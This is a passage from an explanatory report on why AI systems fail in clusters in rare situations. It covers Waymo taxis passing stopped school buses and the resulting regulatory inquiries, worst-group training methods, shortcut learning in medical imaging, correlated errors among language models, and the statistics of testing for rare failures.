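Much of the public evidence came from cameras meant to catch human drivers. In 2024, the Austin Independent School District in Texas installed stop-arm cameras on all 519 of its buses, and citations for illegal passing began soon afterwards, according to School Transportation News. The cameras photograph vehicles that fail to stop or to stay stopped. When Waymo's taxis started passing stopped school buses, the district already had a way to record each case and send the company a $300 ticket.

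By 24 November 2025, the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo taxis since the start of the school year. In its letter to the company, quoted in The Robot Report, the district described one taxi that passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle". By late January, the count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

These figures differ from the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report, partly because the district counted every illegal pass it recorded, while Waymo counted only citations it had traced to the conflict between its priority feature and its new predictions. The citation counts also differ, since the district had issued 20 by 5 December (The Washington Times, 2025). At least eight of those were therefore not among Waymo's 12, either because they had another cause or because Waymo had not yet traced them.

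Some passes also came after the repair. Austin officials pointed to at least three after 17 November, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* dates one to 1 December. Waymo's list of linked citations ends on 14 November. The company may have concluded that the later passes had a different cause, but it does not discuss them in its report.

Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations. A district with a camera on every bus will catch more violations, so the difference from Austin's count does not show that the taxis behaved worse in Austin. The cameras also photograph only vehicles that break the law, so they cannot show how many times a Waymo taxi waited properly. Waymo's records are a better source for that because the cars also log the encounters that go well.

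Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. Whatever the cause of the failures, this would have prevented most encounters with stopped school buses, though the cars would have been just as likely to fail in any that remained. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient and claimed to do better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo did agree to collect data on school buses jointly with the Austin district.

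### A remote worker's wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, another Waymo taxi passed an Austin school bus. This time the car did not act on its own assessment of whether it was in the way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary but draws on video of the whole event.

The bus had stopped to pick up students in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The empty taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane.

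The taxi sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Remote assistance is staffed by employees or contractors who advise a car that cannot resolve a situation by itself. Another car passed the bus while the taxi waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the taxi followed, and nobody was hit.

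Like the taxis in the previous autumn's failures, this one stopped, waited and then went on too early, so the failures would look the same to a bystander or a camera on the bus. The earlier taxis had moved because of a wrong prediction about a priority vehicle, but this one moved after a person gave it wrong information. Reordering the priorities could not have prevented that, because nothing requires the taxi to keep waiting if the software treats the bus as having no active signals.

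The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or had a clear view and misjudged it. It is also unclear why the software needed to ask, since the lights were strobing in plain daylight. The car had already stopped safely, and waiting a little longer would have caused only a short delay. A stricter design could keep the car stopped despite a "No" while its own sensors detected some sign of a stop arm, or could require a second person to confirm the answer.

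Remote help can still prevent far more failures than it causes. Suppose taxis stop for 10,000 school buses and refer 500 of those cases to remote workers. If the software would have got 50 of them wrong and the workers get five wrong, illegal passes fall by 45. The remaining five would still cluster at school buses, because those are the cases being referred. Individual workers' mistakes are less uniform than a software fault shared by every car. But the workers may all use the same screens, training and question wording, and a flaw in any of those would affect many answers.

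Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven developers of automated vehicles, reported that they refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene. He found that the companies differed widely in where they based these workers, what qualifications they required and how much connection delay they allowed. In his letter to NHTSA, he asked the agency to investigate remote assistance, which he described as a possible safeguard that can add new risks without proper oversight.

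In its December information request, sent almost six weeks before the Oltorf Street incident, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote worker used to decide that a taxi could proceed despite a stopped school bus. NHTSA also defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. Under that definition, a wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan and a wrong prediction in the car are failures of the same system, and both belong to one failure cluster.

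### The recall query

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, which was still under way in November. NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and, on 6 November 2026, opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that they all use the fifth-generation driving system covered by the original recall. They make up nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

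NHTSA opened the query because of when the incidents happened. In its opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and dates "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the repair. The agency will assess the repair and look for the causes of the later incidents. It has not found that the repair failed, but the query could lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

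The size of that majority is not public. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, and its summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district. News reports of the query, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), still give 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. The Austin figure comes from the district's letter of November 2025, when the repair was only days old, so nearly all of those violations must have happened before the repair or during its rollout. If NHTSA counted those violations, its file must also contain many later incidents missing from the district's early figures.

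Waymo's taxis kept passing school buses after the repair, and most of the incidents on NHTSA's list happened then. The repaired software had been on the road for much longer than the nine weeks of the faulty release, so this doesn't show that the taxis were failing as often as before. Waymo and NHTSA may also be counting different things. Waymo's recall addressed one cause, while NHTSA's information request covered any pass of a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or that had its stop arm out, whatever the reason. Even if Waymo removed the priority conflict completely, the later incidents could have come from wrong answers by remote workers or from causes that nobody has published. The hotfix may also have failed in some of the situations it was meant for. The public record doesn't settle which of these explains the later incidents.

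Waymo reported in December 2025 that its robotaxis had caused no collisions by passing stopped school buses, and none of the accounts of these incidents describes one. A Waymo taxi did hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but NHTSA is treating that as a separate case. The absence of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but a few dozen passes are too few to show how often such a pass would injure a child. Waymo also acknowledged in the recall report that driving past a stopped bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying put.

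The comparison with human drivers is plausible but hard to check. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the taxi, so the human standard is not high. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no rate for either people or taxis. Even if taxis turned out to do this less often than people, there would still be a cluster of taxi violations.

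In November 2026, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre and Bot Mutiny both report the statement, which Bot Mutiny says it could not verify. If the statement is accurate, the situation has probably improved, but citations are an incomplete measure because schools close for the summer, many buses may have no cameras, and the first event that Waymo traced to the August release never led to a citation. Waymo found that event through its field monitoring, which could also show how many stopped buses its taxis have met since March and how many they have passed.

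## Why training leaves errors concentrated in rare situations

Waymo's school-bus failures came from a conflict between two parts of its software, not from a shortage of training data. Many other clusters of failures begin in training, because the usual method gives rare situations very little weight. Misleading patterns in the data, labels that group different cases together, and a lack of examples can make the problem worse.

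### Average loss and worst-group loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss. The loss on one example measures how far the output is from the right answer. Standard training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × sum over examples i of loss(θ, i)

If the examples fall into groups, such as clear roads and roads blocked by a fire engine, that average equals

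sum over groups g of (share of examples in g) × (average loss in g)

This is a weighted average, like the overall failure rate R, so a group with 1% of the examples gets only 1% of the weight.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The two objectives can favour different models. In this invented example, the common group has 99% of the data and the rare group has 1%:

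| | Loss in common group | Loss in rare group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.119 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.133 | 0.40 |

Standard training favours Model A, although its loss in the rare group is five times as high. Halving that loss would lower the average loss by only 0.01, the same reduction as cutting the loss in the common group from 0.10 to 0.09.

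Early experiments showed how far a network's accuracy on one group of images can fall below its overall accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. With standard training, the network classified 97.3% of new images correctly overall, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst.

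Low weight only partly explained the errors. The network classified essentially all of its training images correctly, including those in the rare groups, but did badly on new images from those groups. With so little training loss left in any group, switching to group DRO had mixed results. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on the birds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group was blond men.

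Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Under a strong penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 37.8% with standard training to 86.7% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.5%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Blond men make up about 850 of every 100,000 CelebA training images. If they were the worst group under standard training, group DRO would prevent about 400 errors among them and add about 2,700 among everyone else. It would reduce total harm only if an error in the rare group did more than six times as much harm as an error in the other groups. That is unlikely when classifying hair colour but quite plausible when detecting a fire engine in a motorway lane.

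### Cues that fail in rare cases

In most of the bird images, the background alone gives the right answer. A network that relies on it will do well on average and fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. The network may then memorise the few training images that contradict the cue, which would explain why it gets those right and new ones like them wrong.

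A well-known medical example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied an existing network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The researchers then measured its performance separately on cases with and without drains.

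Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

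Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on medical images and text. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so it may have been too weak to show a gap.

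In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, one of those six models, and found a much smaller gap, between an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But software had produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and of five such images that the researchers inspected, three showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain". Errors like these could hide part of the gap.

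A hand-written rule can have the same effect as a learned shortcut, as with Ford's cruise-control rule for stationary vehicles.

### Labels that hide dangerous subtypes

The label "pneumothorax" covers both treated and untreated patients, so a developer can't tell from the label that the two groups should be checked separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform very differently.

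They found another example in a network that detects hip fractures. Its AUC was 0.994, and it detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures. But it detected only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of fractures that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, judging by the detection rates, about seven of the 12 that the network missed.

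A rare subtype is not always difficult. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network on limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Metal hardware appeared in just 11% of the abnormal cases, but it is easy to see, and the network's AUC for those cases was 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal cases, but its signs are subtle, and the original label was "abnormal" for only 60% of cases with it. The network's AUC for joint disease was only 0.76. More examples with equally poor labels might not have helped much.

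Coarse labels also limit group DRO, because it requires a group label for each training example. If a driving dataset labels both a moving car and a fire engine parked across the lane as "vehicle", group DRO cannot give the fire engine more weight than the car. Algorithms can search for unlabelled groups, but people still have to decide which of those groups matter.

### Too few examples of an exception

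Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls these arbitrary facts and gives a lower bound on a model's errors that depends on the share of such facts appearing exactly once in its training data. Language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 30 of 1,000 recorded road scenes are each the only one of their kind, about 3% of future scenes will be of kinds missing from the recording.

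This argument applies less directly to driving. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules. A car that has learned to avoid any large object in its path can avoid a diagonally parked fire engine without having seen one before. It needs examples only of situations where its general rule gives the wrong answer.

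For facts, the effect of rarity is measurable. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. From 16 of the models, they derived this formula:

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀(model size) + 0.46 × log₁₀(number of works on the topic) − 5.19)

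Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size is in billions of parameters. The researchers could not see the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a proxy for how often it appears there. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores.

It gives these predictions for climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, and for preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32:

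| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 100 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The gap grows at first because larger models learn the common topic sooner, and it narrows only once they have little left to learn about that topic. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest of the 16 models had 405 billion parameters. But the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion, followed a similar pattern, scoring 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take a model roughly 30 times as large. Letting the model look up references would be cheaper, and they recommend it for very rare topics.

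### Whether larger models and datasets close the gap

Larger models recall more rare facts, but greater size less reliably fixes errors caused by misleading cues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images with written descriptions, using ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, and two tests with misleading cues. In CelebA, the cue was a person's gender. In UrbanCars, which shows city and country cars pasted onto backgrounds, the cues were the background and a second pasted object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

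The table shows how closely performance tracked model size and dataset size. A rank correlation of 1 means that a larger size always went with a better score, and 0 means there was no such trend.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Dataset size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Average accuracy poorly predicted accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars. Three models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, but their accuracy on their worst UrbanCars group was 86%, 74% and 31%.

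Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on its worst UrbanCars group. But it did better on that group in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so size had no consistent effect on it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports similar results for an older type of image network. Across seven datasets, larger versions were slightly better overall but not consistently better for the worst-off group.

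Data quality seemed to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. None of the 194 models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

Driving data offers a more direct test of whether rare examples help. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on up to four million recordings of human driving, sorted into 23 kinds of scenario. They measured how far the model's planned path strayed from the human driver's. Their fitted curve implies that doubling the whole dataset cuts this error by about 12%.

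They then kept the total at two million recordings but included more examples of two scenarios that the model handled badly. Doubling the examples of those scenarios cut the error in them by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them cut it by 23% to 33%. For these scenarios, adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings reduced error about as much as doubling the entire dataset would on average.

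A smaller path error does not guarantee safer driving. In a simulator where the model's choices affected what happened next, its safety score rose quickly at first with more training recordings, but progress slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a better mix of situations may then help more than additional recordings. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also recommends collecting data for specific situations, because the benefit of extra data differed between lane-keeping, lane changes and turns.

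### When more data or reweighting fails

Training on more examples of a group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its final training included many of them or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them.

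The groups that benefited were not consistently the rarest or those on which the model initially performed worst. According to the researchers, extra data helps when the model represents two groups differently. If it represents older and younger patients similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. By the same reasoning, extra pictures of fire engines would help most if the software represents them differently from other vehicles.

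Reweighting can also target the wrong group. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Researchers had tried balancing the numbers of men and women in its training data, without success. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as shortcuts, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. Once researchers balanced the test images for those objects, the difference in accuracy between the sexes disappeared.

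Alloula and colleagues recreated this kind of problem in four datasets and trained 306 models, using various ways of dividing the data into groups. Some divisions led to worse results than no correction. A car company could make a similar mistake if flashing lights caused its failures, but it noticed only that they happened at night and added thousands of ordinary night scenes to its training data.

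Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that adding new examples will fix the errors. When Feldman and colleagues retrained three detectors on artificial emergency flashes, one became less confident on real footage. *DDB* (2025) reports that adding generated images of rare groups to CelebA usually improved worst-group accuracy, but poor images had to be removed first.

Groups also don't all need equal numbers of training examples. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how a simple mathematical classifier would perform after training on many mixtures of four groups. An equal mixture gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%. A developer may therefore be able to save money by collecting fewer examples of fire engines than of ordinary cars.

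### Why copies and rival models fail alike

Every copy of a model has the same parameters, also called weights, so all copies share any weakness. If each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of being unable to handle a certain scene, about ten of them will have the problem. If 1,000 cars run one model with a 1% chance of the same weakness, the expected number of affected cars is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the problem and a 1% chance that all of them do.

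Copies of a trained system can behave differently. Cars approach a scene from different angles and in different light, and language models usually generate text partly at random, so one copy may succeed where another fails. But the copies still have the same failure rate in a given kind of situation. A second copy is a poor check on the first because it tends to make mistakes in the same situations.

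Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

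These figures may overstate how alike the models are. A tempting wrong option can mislead people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Open-ended questions avoid the first problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems without answer options to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

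Shared errors limit the value of taking a vote among several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

The same problem arises when one model judges another's work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier models from different providers when they judged which of two responses was better. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one, whose parameters are public. The open-weight judges were less accurate, so a developer may have to accept lower accuracy to get an independent second opinion.

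## Why tests before release miss these situations

Training gives rare situations little weight, and so does a test made of randomly chosen scenes. The test may include so few parked fire engines that nobody notices that the system fails to handle them. Testers can choose such scenes on purpose, but only if someone has thought of them.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a situation makes up a share q of all scenes, and the system fails in a share p of its encounters with it. Each random scene then has a chance qp of producing a failure of this kind. The chance that n independent scenes all pass without one is (1 − qp)ⁿ, so

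chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ

The same formula applies to tests of language models, with prompts in place of scenes.

In the hypothetical system described at the start, q was 1/10,000 and p was 30%. A test of 10,000 random scenes would include the rare situation once on average and have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure in it. But a single failure looks like bad luck, and if testers need three before they suspect a pattern, the chance of seeing that many is only about 0.4%.

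| Random scenes tested | At least one failure in the rare situation | Three or more | Expected failures in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 0.4% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 58% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

The system also fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes. After 100,000 scenes, the testers would therefore have about three failures at fire engines mixed in with 100 others (last column), and they would still have to notice what those three had in common.

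The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the test scenes are a fair sample of the scenes the system will meet in use. Test cars tend to repeat the same routes. If they seldom use motorways at night, they will seldom meet a fire engine parked on one, however many miles they drive.

### The rule of three

A test without any failures still leaves room for a low failure rate. Testers usually quote a 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening. For n encounters with one kind of situation,

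(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n encounters with parked fire engines, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such encounters is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 encounters without a failure. If parked fire engines appear in one scene out of 10,000, that takes about three million random scenes. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers then need about 470 encounters, or 4.7 million scenes.

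A test with no failures can therefore support a strong claim about a system's average failure rate but almost no claim about its failure rate in a rare situation. If a system passed all 10,000 random scenes, the upper bound on its overall failure rate would be 0.03%. If only one of those scenes contained a parked fire engine, the upper bound on its failure rate in such scenes would be 95%.

### How many miles would be enough

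In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Their report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, took the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal failure, then n such miles in a row establish R with confidence C, where

C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R

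To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality. The rule of three gives the same figure, dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and would have about 96 fatal failures along the way. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

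Commercial fleets have now covered the shorter distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and the head of Waymo's parent company put the total above 300 million in late October, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026). Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had passed 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis had reached 10 million miles by early December, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this figure may include supervised driving.

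Kalra and Paddock's demonstration requires 275 million miles without a fatal failure, so mileage alone does not complete it. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, and it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Its total also combines many software releases. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the software changes, and at four million miles a week a single release would need about 16 months to reach 275 million. Waymo replaced the faulty release of August 2025 about nine weeks after deploying it widely.

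Driving the full distance would not rule out a cluster of failures either, because Waymo's total includes the miles in which its taxis drove past stopped school buses.

Testing how a car handles a single situation takes fewer miles than measuring its overall death rate. If a fleet meets a parked fire engine once per 100,000 miles, 300 encounters without a failure would take 30 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's hundred test cars would need about 16 months to drive that far, while Waymo's present fleet would need less than eight weeks. A developer can therefore collect this evidence much faster once a large fleet is carrying passengers than it can before release.

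### Scenario catalogues

Testers can get the same number of encounters much faster by staging them. If the staged scenes are realistic, 300 runs toward a parked fire engine on a track or in a simulator provide as much evidence about that situation as three million random scenes. Developers build catalogues of such scenarios from crash records, traffic rules, test drives and their engineers' ideas.

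A catalogue of tests contains only the situations someone thought to include, and it can include the right situation under the wrong conditions. The standard braking tests of Ford's Mach-E included a stationary car, but not at the speeds of the fatal BlueCruise crashes. A test can also end before the failure would occur. Waymo's faulty software would have passed a school-bus test that ended once the taxi had stopped.

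The number of runs needed to test every combination of conditions grows quickly. The fire-engine scene has 4,800 versions if the tests combine five approach speeds, five parking angles, four levels of light, four kinds of weather, three patterns of flashing lights and four timings for a lane change by the car ahead. Testing each version 300 times would take 1.44 million runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a track.

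Some scenes are hard to classify even after someone has imagined them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Each part of that scene is ordinary, and a catalogue could list every part without combining them.

Real crashes give testers scenarios they don't have to imagine, but only ones where people fail. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But few human drivers would pass a school bus because they thought they were in its way, so records of human crashes are unlikely to include that failure.

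Catalogue test results are also hard to convert into a failure rate, because a system that passes 98% of its scenarios may fail in situations that come up daily or in ones that come up once in a decade. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that there is currently no sound basis for judging what each test method contributes to a safety assessment.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers focus on rare scenes and still estimate how often the system would fail on the road. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates the need for it with the example of one car following another. Sudden braking by the first car leads to a collision only at speeds and distances near the edge of safe operation, so most random tests cover safe cases.

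Let P(x) be the probability of scene x in normal driving and Q(x) its probability in the test. Testers draw n scenes from Q and weight each failure by the ratio of the two:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over tests i of fail(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed in test i and 0 if it did not. A failure in a scene that is 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

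Suppose testers raise the share of the hypothetical rare scene from 1 in 10,000 to one half. In 1,000 tests, they would see it about 500 times and record about 150 failures. Each failure is weighted by the scene's original share divided by its test share, or 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. Together, the failures add 150 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which matches the rare scene's true contribution. The estimate's standard error would be about 7.5% of its value. Random testing would need roughly 5.9 million scenes to be as precise.

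The method has two weaknesses that matter for failure clusters. First, testers must know how common the rare scene is. If they assume 1 in 10,000 scenes and the true figure is 1 in 2,000, the estimate will be five times too low. Second, Q must include every situation in which the system might fail. If Q contains no parked fire engines, the estimate will leave out failures involving them, however many tests the team runs. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) make a related point about the industry's move from road tests to simulators, which is that a simulator is not a solution without a way to choose which scenarios to run. Search algorithms can help choose them, but only from the scenes that the simulator can produce.

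### What simulators leave out

Many simulations skip the sensors and give the driving software a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. This takes little computing power and is a reasonable way to test decisions such as whether to wait for a bus. But it cannot reveal a detection failure like the one in Philadelphia, because the stopped car is already on the list.

Simulators that generate camera images and radar echoes can test detection, as long as they reproduce whatever causes the failure. A simulator that draws emergency lights as coloured patches would leave out the glare that disrupted the detectors in Feldman and colleagues' experiments. Engineers would probably add the glare only once they knew it mattered.

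When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars follow their recorded paths even if the simulated car brakes or changes lanes. Simulations also often leave out people who are part of the system. A simulator in which remote workers always gave the right answer would have shown the taxi on East Oltorf Street waiting for the bus.

### Heavy-tailed surprises

Testing and fixing works best when the number of dangerous situations is manageable. Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical automated vehicle systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, and its developers fix every problem they see.

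| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each type comes up once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of types seen in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

In general, if type i comes up at a rate of rᵢ per mile and the developers fix each type after seeing it once, the rate of surprises left after m test miles is

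sum over types i of rᵢ × e^(−rᵢm)

After about 1,000 fixes, the developers of the second system would have reduced the rate of surprises by only 1%. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles. Koopman calls this kind of distribution, in which very rare types of surprise together make up much of the risk, a heavy tail.

Developers can get some idea of which case they are in by counting how often each type of surprise occurs. In the first system, nearly every type would have occurred several times in the billion miles. In the second, about 99% of the surprises would be the only one of their type. Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed implies that about 99% of future surprises would also be of new types.

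It is not clear how closely real driving resembles the second system. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, write that improbable, dangerous scenes seem endless even after millions of test miles, but that nobody had rigorously defined or analysed the problem.

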